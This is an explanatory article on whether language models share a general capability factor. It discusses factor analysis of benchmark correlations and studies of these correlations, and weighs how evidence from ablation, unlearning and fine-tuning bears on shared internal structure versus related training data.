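# Benchmark correlations and targeted damage as evidence for a general capability factor in language models

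## What is a general capability factor, and how could damaging a model test it?

A general capability factor, or general factor for short, is a statistical variable that accounts for much of what language models' scores on many tests have in common. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of mathematics problems. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904 and attributed it to a single underlying ability, which he called *g*. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to language models, treating models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects.

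Researchers can also switch off part of a trained language model, or train it to lose chosen knowledge, and then measure which other abilities decline. Psychologists can rarely run experiments like this. Whether the results are evidence about the general factor depends on how one interprets that factor.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose researchers run five models on three benchmarks and get these (invented) percentages:

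| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 75 |

Models D and E are above average in every column and A is below average in every column, while B and C are mixed. A correlation measures how closely scores on two benchmarks move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when models that are above average on one benchmark tend to be above average on the other. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with history at 0.6. Each correlation is calculated across all five models and can't be found from one model's scores alone.

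Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this definition to language models, requiring that every pairwise correlation be above zero and be calculated from at least five models. Real leaderboards easily meet this condition.

The simplest account of a positive manifold is the one-factor equation:

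score = loading × factor + remainder

or, for model *i* on benchmark *j*, $x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + e_{ij}$. Analysts first rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1. The factor $\theta_i$ is one number per model. The loading $\lambda_j$ is one number per benchmark and gives the strength of the relation between that benchmark and the factor. The remainder holds everything else, including skills that only this benchmark needs, wrongly marked answers and luck.

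If the remainders of different benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. In the invented table, loadings of 0.89 for mathematics, 0.89 for coding and 0.67 for history reproduce all three correlations. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor has an expected score 0.89 standard deviations above average in mathematics, but only 0.67 in history. The close fit is unsurprising, because three loadings can be chosen to match just three correlations. With four benchmarks, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the equation can fail.

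When it fails, the cause is often a group factor, a variable that some benchmarks share beyond what the general factor explains. If the table included a second mathematics benchmark, also with a loading of 0.89, the equation would imply a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If the actual correlation were 0.95, they would have something else in common, perhaps a specifically mathematical skill or just a similar question format. Krakauer looks for group factors in a similar way, by subtracting the general factor from the scores and checking which benchmarks still correlate.

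The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores across models) that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 80%, 80% and 45%, or 68% on average. Published percentages aren't always comparable, because some refer to all the variance in the scores and others only to the common variance, the part that benchmarks share. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that an analysis that extracts a single factor assigns it 100% of the common variance by construction. In Zhu's data, a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, the leading dimension accounts for 79.4% of the total variance.

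### Three claims under one name

The claim that language models have a general factor can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

The weakest claim, the summary claim, is that one number per model captures most of the differences among models' scores. It describes only the table of scores, so correlations are enough to settle it, and they come close to guaranteeing it. Whenever all the correlations are positive, the best single weighted sum of the scores gives every benchmark a positive weight. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a human intelligence test, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) accordingly treat *g*, the general intelligence factor, as a mathematical consequence of the positive correlations among tests, not as a necessary explanation of them.

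The common-cause claim is the stronger claim that a single cause makes the scores rise and fall together. That cause need not resemble a mental faculty. Model size is an obvious candidate, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for it. Correlations alone cannot establish a common cause, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. Adjusting statistically for model size or release date helps rule out some of these structures, and experiments that vary how developers train models would too.

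The strongest claim, the internal claim, is that the common cause is a part or property inside each trained model, so mathematics, coding and history in model E all depend on it. The common-cause claim can be true even if the internal claim is false. Suppose a larger training budget pays for more mathematical and historical text, and the resulting network handles the two subjects with separate sets of neurons. The budget would then explain why mathematics and history scores correlate across models, even though nothing inside model E supports both subjects.

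Krakauer similarly distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. In language models, the cause could be something that acts during development or a working part of the finished network, and testing these two possibilities requires different experiments.

### Comparing models and changing one model

Correlations across benchmarks are evidence about differences between models, while the internal claim is about what happens within one model. Psychologists have argued for two decades over whether evidence about differences between individuals can support conclusions about what happens within one individual.

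*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argued that a factor derived from differences between people carries no information about how any one person produces an answer. On this analysis, the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on the test" only compares Einstein with some other, less intelligent person, and doesn't describe how his mind works. Height, by contrast, works the same way within a person as between people, because Einstein could reach the upper shelves by wearing platform shoes, and a taller man in his place could reach them too. Nobody had shown that intelligence also works the same way in both cases.

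Weinberger objected that a variable that is a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a factor is relative, so it can change without any change in the individual. For example, if ten stronger models join a leaderboard, model D's factor score falls even though model D is the same. Borsboom conceded, however, that he found a purely between-person reading unsatisfying, and that it makes little sense of projects such as the search for genes for intelligence. The exchange therefore leaves the internal claim open. To find out whether the factor behaves like height, one needs to change an individual and observe what happens.

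Suppose researchers disable the neurons in model E that are most important for mathematics and run the benchmarks again. Mathematics falls from 70 to 30, coding from 55 to 40 and history from 75 to 74. The losses of 40, 15 and 1 points form one row of a damage matrix, a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each capability. This is a within-model comparison because it compares one network before and after the damage. History barely falls, even though history and mathematics scores correlate at 0.6 across the five original models. Both results can hold because the correlation measures whether models that score higher in mathematics also tend to score higher in history, while the damage test measures how much model E's history score depends on the disabled neurons.

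Conversely, a part that every capability depends on may not be the general factor. Damage to the layer that converts text into numbers would ruin every score in every model. But if all five models have an equally good version of that layer, it doesn't explain why E outscores A. To fully support the internal claim, researchers would have to find a part that many capabilities need and show that differences in that part account for the differences among models.

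### Four ways to change a network

Interventions in this field change a network's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of the connections between the network's units, or neurons. Activations are the values those units take while the network processes a particular text.

Ablation means switching off or replacing chosen parts of a trained network, typically by overriding activations while the model runs. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a task and gave them the activations they would have had on a slightly different problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. They also tried setting the neurons to their average value or to zero. A fall in scores after ablation means little without a control, because removing enough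 neurons of any kind will harm a network. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) therefore compares removing the neurons most important for a subject with removing the same number of unimportant ones.

Unlearning is further training, or some other change to the weights, that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Researchers usually prepare a forget set of texts on the unwanted subject and a retain set of texts on which the model should still perform well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used three methods in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. The first combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The second pushes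 the weights far from their original values while training on the retain set. The third scrambles the model's activations on forget texts while keeping its activations on retain texts as they were.

Model editing has a narrower target, often a single fact such as the city where a company has its headquarters. Editing methods commonly locate the components that seem to store the fact, change the weights there and freeze everything else. This relies on knowledge being stored in separable places. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that it is not, because a network that represents far more features than it has dimensions must store them on top of one another. Any set of weights that holds the target fact would therefore also hold parts of other features.

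Fine-tuning is further training on a new, usually smaller set of examples. It is normally meant to add a skill, but it can also weaken older abilities, a side effect researchers call forgetting. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned copies of one model on 85 different tasks, one task per copy. For each copy, they measured how much worse it had become at predicting each of about 140,000 passages from the original training data. The results form a damage matrix with a row for each of the 85 tasks and a column for each passage, where a coarser study would have a column for each capability.

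Collateral damage is loss of performance on capabilities that the intervention did not target. How much a study finds depends on what the researchers test. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measure losses on the forget set itself, on other texts from the same subject area, and on texts from unrelated areas. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) separates harm to other facts in the same kind of task from harm to the same fact in a different kind of task, such as recognising a true statement instead of producing it.

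The amount of collateral damage also depends on the baseline. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts only losses that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. A model that had never read any biology would probably be worse at medicine too, so under this stricter definition, some of the drop in medicine after unlearning biology isn't collateral damage. But retraining a large model from scratch is rarely practical, so Su and colleagues instead use the difference in performance before and after unlearning.

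### Shared parts or related training

If an intervention aimed at mathematics also lowers coding performance, one explanation is a shared substrate, parts of the network on which both capabilities causally depend. For example, if both use the same neurons, damaging those neurons harms both. Wybitul and colleagues work with the related idea of entanglement, which covers shared representations, processing pathways and parameters.

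The other explanation is training exposure, the amount and mixture of training data relevant to a capability. Developers who collect a lot of mathematical text may well collect a lot of code too, and then the two scores will correlate across models regardless of the networks' internal structure. Krakauer raises this possibility for benchmark correlations in general, since language models train on overlapping collections of internet text. Exposure can also produce joint losses within one model. A forget set of mathematical documents is likely to contain some code, so unlearning it directly affects coding. Wybitul and colleagues suspect similar mixing in their own data, where Wikipedia articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that isn't labeled as biology.

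The central question is whether capabilities decline together because they depend on the same parts of the network or because the network learned them from related material. Both explanations can be true. Training on related material may lead a network to form shared parts, so finding shared neurons does not show how they formed. Nor does related training data show that two capabilities use separate neurons. To separate the explanations, researchers have to hold the training data fixed and vary how the network organises what it learns, or vary the data and keep the organisation as similar as they can.

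## What do correlations across benchmarks show?

Correlations across models show how strongly two capabilities vary together, which a theory of shared network parts or related training would have to explain. They can't show whether the two capabilities share parts of a network. Since 2023, researchers have measured these correlations in samples ranging from 19 models to more than 4,000.

### How strongly do scores rise and fall together?

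Kearns credits the first factor analysis of language models to Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models with between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The 27 tasks came from HELM, a public test suite, and included summarising news articles, solving school mathematics problems and predicting the next word of tweets. Scores on most pairs of tasks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.56.

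Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. All correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. People's scores on varied mental tests typically correlate at only 0.45 to 0.50.

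Part of that gap comes from measurement. Chance variation in scores weakens correlations, but less so on longer tests. The models' tests had a median of 300 questions, more than most people could answer without tiring. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests' narrow coverage also contributes to the gap. All 12 use text, and in people the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Even so, the models' correlations remain higher than people's.

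More recent samples give broadly similar figures. Kearns took 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard and the 19 parts of a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which consists mostly of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation was 0.64, and the individual values ran from 0.11 to 0.93. Zhu's 12 benchmarks averaged 0.79 and Krakauer's eight averaged 0.82. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's method note gives the last two figures in reverse order, which looks like a slip.)

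All these averages depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark whose models range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any other benchmark would rank those two models in the same order, so the correlations are bound to be high. Rankings have more room to differ when a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024.

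### Why do studies find one factor, three or eight?

Analysts usually start with principal components to decide how many factors to keep. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance. Each later component does the same with the variance that is left. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance.

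For the invented scores of models A to E in mathematics, coding and history, the eigenvalues are 2.34, 0.46 and 0.20. They add up to 3, so the leading component accounts for 2.34/3, or 78%, of the variance. The one-factor equation gave 68% for the same table. Component analysis tends to give higher percentages than factor analysis because a component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark.

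Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component that explains less variance than a single benchmark is a poor summary. But chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates thousands of random tables the same size as the real one and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random tables.

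Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can disagree. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks and only nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep two components. But the 95th percentile for the second eigenvalue in random tables of that size was 1.92, so parallel analysis supports only one. In Zhu's data, both rules keep one component. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57.

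Most recent studies that use parallel analysis keep a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the total variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. But Kearns kept five factors, probably in part because the sample was larger. Chance correlations are tiny with 4,395 models, so parallel analysis keeps even weak factors.

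Burnell and colleagues chose three factors by the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it uses. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight. Zhu reports that they applied Kaiser's rule and a target for total variance to 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Kaiser's rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, but random numbers in a table of that shape would give many eigenvalues above 1, the largest of them above 3. The rule therefore does little to exclude noise, though this doesn't prove that any of the eight factors is noise.

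| Study | Models and tests | Rule | Factors kept | Share of the leading factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 group | 65.6% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of common variance |
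| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79.4% of total variance (component) |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 90% of total variance (component) |

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component explains about half the variance in scores, the lowest recent figure. It may be lower than others because the analysis covered a wider range of benchmarks, created since 2023 and including tests of computer use, vision and game playing. Many models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

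A second component was borderline statistically significant. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks such as office work on a computer, and negative weights on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". This suggests that a developer's priorities can noticeably affect the pattern of its models' scores. The evidence is weak, though, and five similar models from one company don't count as five independent confirmations.

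### One-factor, hierarchical and bifactor models

Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, but a one-factor model fit their correlations poorly, partly because some tests were almost interchangeable. European and American history, for example, correlated at 0.97. Analysts handle such overlaps by combining a general factor with group factors in one of two main ways.

In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects scores only through the group factors:

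group factor = *γ* × general factor + the group's own part

score = *λ* × group factor + remainder

In a bifactor model, each score depends directly on both:

score = *a* × general factor + *b* × group factor + remainder

with the general and group factors uncorrelated. The difference is easiest to see with two mathematics tests. Under the hierarchical model, if the general factor contributes twice as much to algebra scores as the mathematics group's own part does, the same ratio must hold for arithmetic. The bifactor model allows algebra to depend mostly on the general factor and arithmetic mostly on the mathematical one. A hierarchical model is therefore a bifactor model with extra restrictions, and on the same data the bifactor model will always fit at least as well. Better fit alone is a poor reason to prefer it.

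Ilić and Gignac first tried a hierarchical model with four group factors borrowed from research on human intelligence, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They then fitted a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. They added one of those pairs after a statistical check showed it would improve the fit. The final model fit acceptably, and the tests' average loading on the general factor was 0.81. But because they adjusted the model to the data, its fit to the same data is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

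Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but their results don't settle whether there is also a general factor. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. The factors also correlated with each other, at 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. A hierarchical model could account for these correlations with a general factor with loadings of about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.5 on reasoning and 0.4 on language modelling. The general factor would then be almost the same as comprehension. This is only a possibility, because with 29 models all three correlations are very uncertain.

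The most thorough comparison is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which tested six structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of individual questions from six benchmarks, fitted every structure to the models' answers to each set, and checked how well each structure predicted answers they had held back.

| Structure | Mismatch with correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers (AUC, higher is better) |
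|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most flexible structure, in the last row, matched the correlations best but predicted held-back answers much worse than the plain bifactor model, which suggests it was fitting noise. The structure with six unrelated factors predicted individual answers as well as any other, presumably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide, but it implies that benchmarks don't correlate with each other. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model because it did well at both matching the correlations and predicting answers. Its advantage over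 the hierarchical model is slight, at 0.95 against 0.94.

The researchers also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The flexible ones still fitted well, even though a "mathematics" factor now covered a random mixture of questions. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks' labels correspond to separate abilities. There was stronger support for the general factor, since it was stable across the random draws of questions, and every structure underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate. Fit can rule out unrelated benchmarks, and it counts against a single factor with no narrower factors beneath it. Neither fit nor the correlations can show that the general factor is a cause.

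### How much follows from size and release date?

Larger and newer models tend to score higher on nearly everything. If size and age fully explained the correlations between benchmarks, those correlations should disappear among models of the same size and age.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. The relation was steep up to about 10 billion parameters and much flatter after that. Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of size on every factor in their bifactor model, adjusting for who submitted each language model and how its developers trained it. On their scale, the slope was 1.05 for the general factor and 0.52 for the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style knowledge. The slopes for the factors specific to the other five benchmarks were between −0.08 and 0.13. So size seems to raise scores on most of these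 benchmarks mainly through whatever they have in common.

To remove the effect of size directly, Kearns fitted a curve for each of the 19 subtasks, an S-shaped one that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the differences across subtasks. The average correlation fell by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negative.

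Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size, citing a further comparison. An ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. In a second analysis, which let size influence the factors, the dominant factor split into two that accounted for 41% and 36%. But the second analysis also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. When Kearns used the S-shaped relation without any information about size, the two leading factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The change of curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The two large factors also both correlate with size, so they probably correlate with each other, and there could still be a general factor above them.

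Developers of leading commercial models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Before the adjustment, release date accounted for about half of the differences in models' scores on the leading factor. The adjustment reduced that factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor solution from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 percentage points. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. It also changes with the sample. The fall was 24.1 points when Zhu kept one row per base model. Among 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), it was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute.

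Removing the time trend had a similar effect on the results for Krakauer's 19 models. The leading component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive.

The adjustments show that size or date, as measured here, accounts for only part of the pattern, but none of the adjusted figures estimates the "true" general factor. Zhu points out that release date stands for everything that improves over time, including data, algorithms and later stages of training. If those improvements raise a real general ability, subtracting the time trend removes part of that ability. But models released in the same month, or with the same number of parameters, can still differ in their budgets and training data, and those differences may explain some of the remaining correlations.

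### Why 4,000 models are not 4,000 cases

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate case, but many entries on a public leaderboard are closely related. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded base model, merge two existing models by combining their weights, or store a model's weights at lower numerical precision, and then submit the result. The new entry scores much like the model or models it was made from.

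Suppose four people each submit a lightly fine-tuned copy of the invented model D, and each copy scores the same as D. The table now has nine rows instead of five, and the correlation between coding and history rises from 0.6 to 0.79, although nobody has built a model with a new combination of strengths. Copies of a different model could lower the correlation instead. Either way, the standard formulas give the result more precision, because they assume nine independent cases. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it biases the estimated structure towards whichever model families have the most descendants.

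Ilić and Gignac dealt with the problem by removing near-duplicates. They began with 3,862 models and removed those with almost identical scores, those no longer on the site, and finally those with similar names and the same number of parameters. That left the 591 models. They got much the same results with less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that the strong general factor in their data doesn't come from the near-duplicates removed in the last step. Kearns, however, used every model with complete results.

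Hardy and colleagues kept related models in the data and estimated that about 9% of the variation was associated with the contributor (the person or organisation that submitted the model), compared with 4% for the network's architecture. After they adjusted for such influences, models' positions on the general factor still agreed fairly well with the published ranking (a correlation of 0.86), but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained there.

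Zhu's sample has a milder form of the problem, since one model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons before answering. Reducing the data to one row per base model removed only 7 of the 96 rows, but raised the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because that share is so sensitive to which rows are included, it is a weak basis for comparing studies. Even models with no common ancestor aren't fully independent, because their developers train them on overlapping text and copy each other's methods.

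### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer divided models released between 2019 and 2025 into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The leading component's share of the variance was 79% in the earliest period, rose to 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 80% and 64% in the last two periods. In Krakauer's account, all developers at first relied on larger networks and more data, and later began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

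The samples are far too small to support this. The four periods contain 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. With four models, the leading component must account for at least a third of the variance, and with three models at least half, whatever the scores are. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to the last period and calls its apparent second factor descriptive. The better-supported comparison uses five benchmarks and the two middle periods, between which the leading component's share fell from 92% to 77%, but it has only seven models in each period. A test for a change over time gave a p-value of 0.004, but Krakauer notes that the test is also flawed, because its successive samples consist almost entirely of the same models.

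Another, simpler explanation for a fall in correlations is that leading models' scores get closer together as they approach full marks on a benchmark. Chance and quirks of the test can easily outweigh the small differences that remain, so correlations would fall even if the models' underlying abilities were as closely linked as before.

When Krakauer subtracted the leading component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as hidden specialisation, with gains in one skill coming at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone produces negative correlations. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal spread, the average correlation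 would have to be −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, which fits the idea of two group factors.

### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks tested such work, including GDPval, a set of tasks from real occupations, and Terminal-Bench, in which models operate a computer through typed commands. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and used two methods.

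The structural test checks whether the four economic benchmarks form their own factor. After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis supported only one factor for all 12 benchmarks, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four did group together, but the factors were strongly correlated and no retention rule justified having three.

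In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. He summarised those 11 both as a plain average and as three factors, re-estimating the factors each time without the models whose scores he was predicting. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small but statistically clear, so by this test a single average leaves out some predictive information. The gain appeared individually for three of the four economic benchmarks.

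The results conflict because the two tests set very different thresholds. With a sample of 96, parallel analysis would have counted a second dimension as a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded 1.57, which is more than one and a half benchmarks' worth of variance. The actual second eigenvalue was 0.91. A dimension too weak to pass that threshold can still improve predictions slightly, so when parallel analysis yields one factor, a second may still exist that the data don't clearly show.

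The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. They beat the plain average with two prediction methods based on weighted sums, but the plain average did better with two based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. When Zhu hid each economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu did not try the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

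## Which causal structures fit the correlations, and what damage does each predict?

Benchmark scores could rise and fall together because of a single cause inside each model, because different tests need some of the same small parts of the model, because abilities help each other develop, or because of something outside the finished model, such as the training budget. The same correlations often fit more than one of these structures. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by removing what one test needs, because the structures imply different losses on the other tests.

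Suppose four tests, A, B, C and D, all correlate with one another at 0.5 across many models, which is somewhat below the average correlation in most samples of real models. The leading component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, or 62.5% of the total variance of 4. Each of the other three components accounts for 12.5%. All four structures can produce these figures.

### One cause inside each model

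The one-factor equation becomes a causal theory if the factor is something inside each test-taker, as Spearman (1904) believed. In the theory, as summarised in Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), each score depends on this general factor, which affects every test, a specific factor, which affects only that test, and chance error. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. In a language model, it might be a component that keeps track of the steps in an argument, provided that every benchmark requires that component.

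In the four-test example, the general part accounts for half of each test's variance. Each loading is therefore √0.5, or about 0.71, and the product of any two loadings is 0.5.

A single common cause also restricts the pattern of correlations when loadings are unequal. The ratio between two tests' correlations with a third test is the same whichever third test is used. If A, B, C and D had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, A would correlate with C at 0.63 and with D at 0.54, and B would correlate with them at 0.56 and 0.48. A's correlation is 1.125 times B's in both cases. Spearman looked for this pattern, which psychologists called a hierarchy, and treated it as proof of a general factor.

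### Many small parts, some of them shared

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, showed with dice that the proof fails. Throw a handful of dice and add up the score. Then leave half of them lying, throw the others again and add up a second score. Over many repetitions the two scores correlate at one-half, because half the dice count towards both. More generally:

correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first score × dice in second score)

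Two scores from 20 and 21 dice, with five in common, correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson then designed ten imaginary tests that depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests but never more than five, so no die affected all ten tests as a general factor would. Thomson threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion. A value near 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04. The theoretical correlations between the dice tests differed from those of a set of tests with a true general factor by only 0.016 on average. Thomson calculated that telling the two sets apart would take more than 1,000 boys.

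Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and he concluded only that Spearman's calculations did not settle whether general ability exists. In later versions, known as the sampling model or bonds model, each test uses a random sample of the elements. If one test uses a fraction $p_1$ of all the elements and another uses a fraction $p_2$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$ (Tredoux 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

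In the four-test example, suppose there are 1,000 independent elements and each test uses a random 500. Two tests then share about 250, and their correlation is 250/√(500 × 500) = 0.5. The overlap rarely differs from 250 by more than about 16, so nearly all the correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.53. In a language model, an element might be a small learned procedure, such as carrying a digit in addition or copying a name from earlier in the text. Models would differ in how well they had learned each procedure. An element can't be a particular neuron, because the neurons of two separately trained networks don't correspond one to one.

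Shalizi simulated a larger version, with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test drew on some of 500 shared abilities and on others that no other test used. Only three abilities counted towards all 11 tests. A factor analysis nevertheless found one factor that accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check did not reject a one-factor model (p = 0.71). In 1,000 repetitions with new overlaps between the tests' abilities, the factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average.

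Shalizi argues that a dominant factor is not evidence of a dominant cause. Positive correlations guarantee a leading factor, and it will often look large. When Shalizi filled tables for five tests with random positive correlations, a single factor still accounted for 47% of the variance on average. Shalizi compares using factor analysis to find causes to telling the time with a stopped clock, which may happen to be right but is no evidence of the time. By this argument, the 90% that Krakauer found for the leading component is no evidence of a single cause inside language models.

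Shalizi concedes that random sampling from one pool has a weakness too, because its simulated scores pass a one-factor test that real intelligence test scores fail. A one-factor model also fit language models' scores poorly, at least in Ilić and Gignac's data.

Process overlap theory is a modern relative of Thomson's model that allows for clusters of similar tests. Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed it in *Process Overlap Theory* as an account of human intelligence. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) say that tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, which include several general processes that control attention and others specific to one domain. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that all tests correlate because they all draw on the general processes, but only tests of the same ability or subject also share domain-specific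 ones.

In an invented example, A and B are mathematics tests and C and D are history tests. Each test uses 400 processes: a random 200 of 400 general ones and a random 200 of the 400 specific to its subject. A and B share about 100 general and 100 mathematical processes, or half of the processes each uses, so they correlate at 0.5. A and C share only about 100 general processes, so they correlate at 0.25. An analyst would find a general factor and two group factors, although no single process has a large effect on every test.

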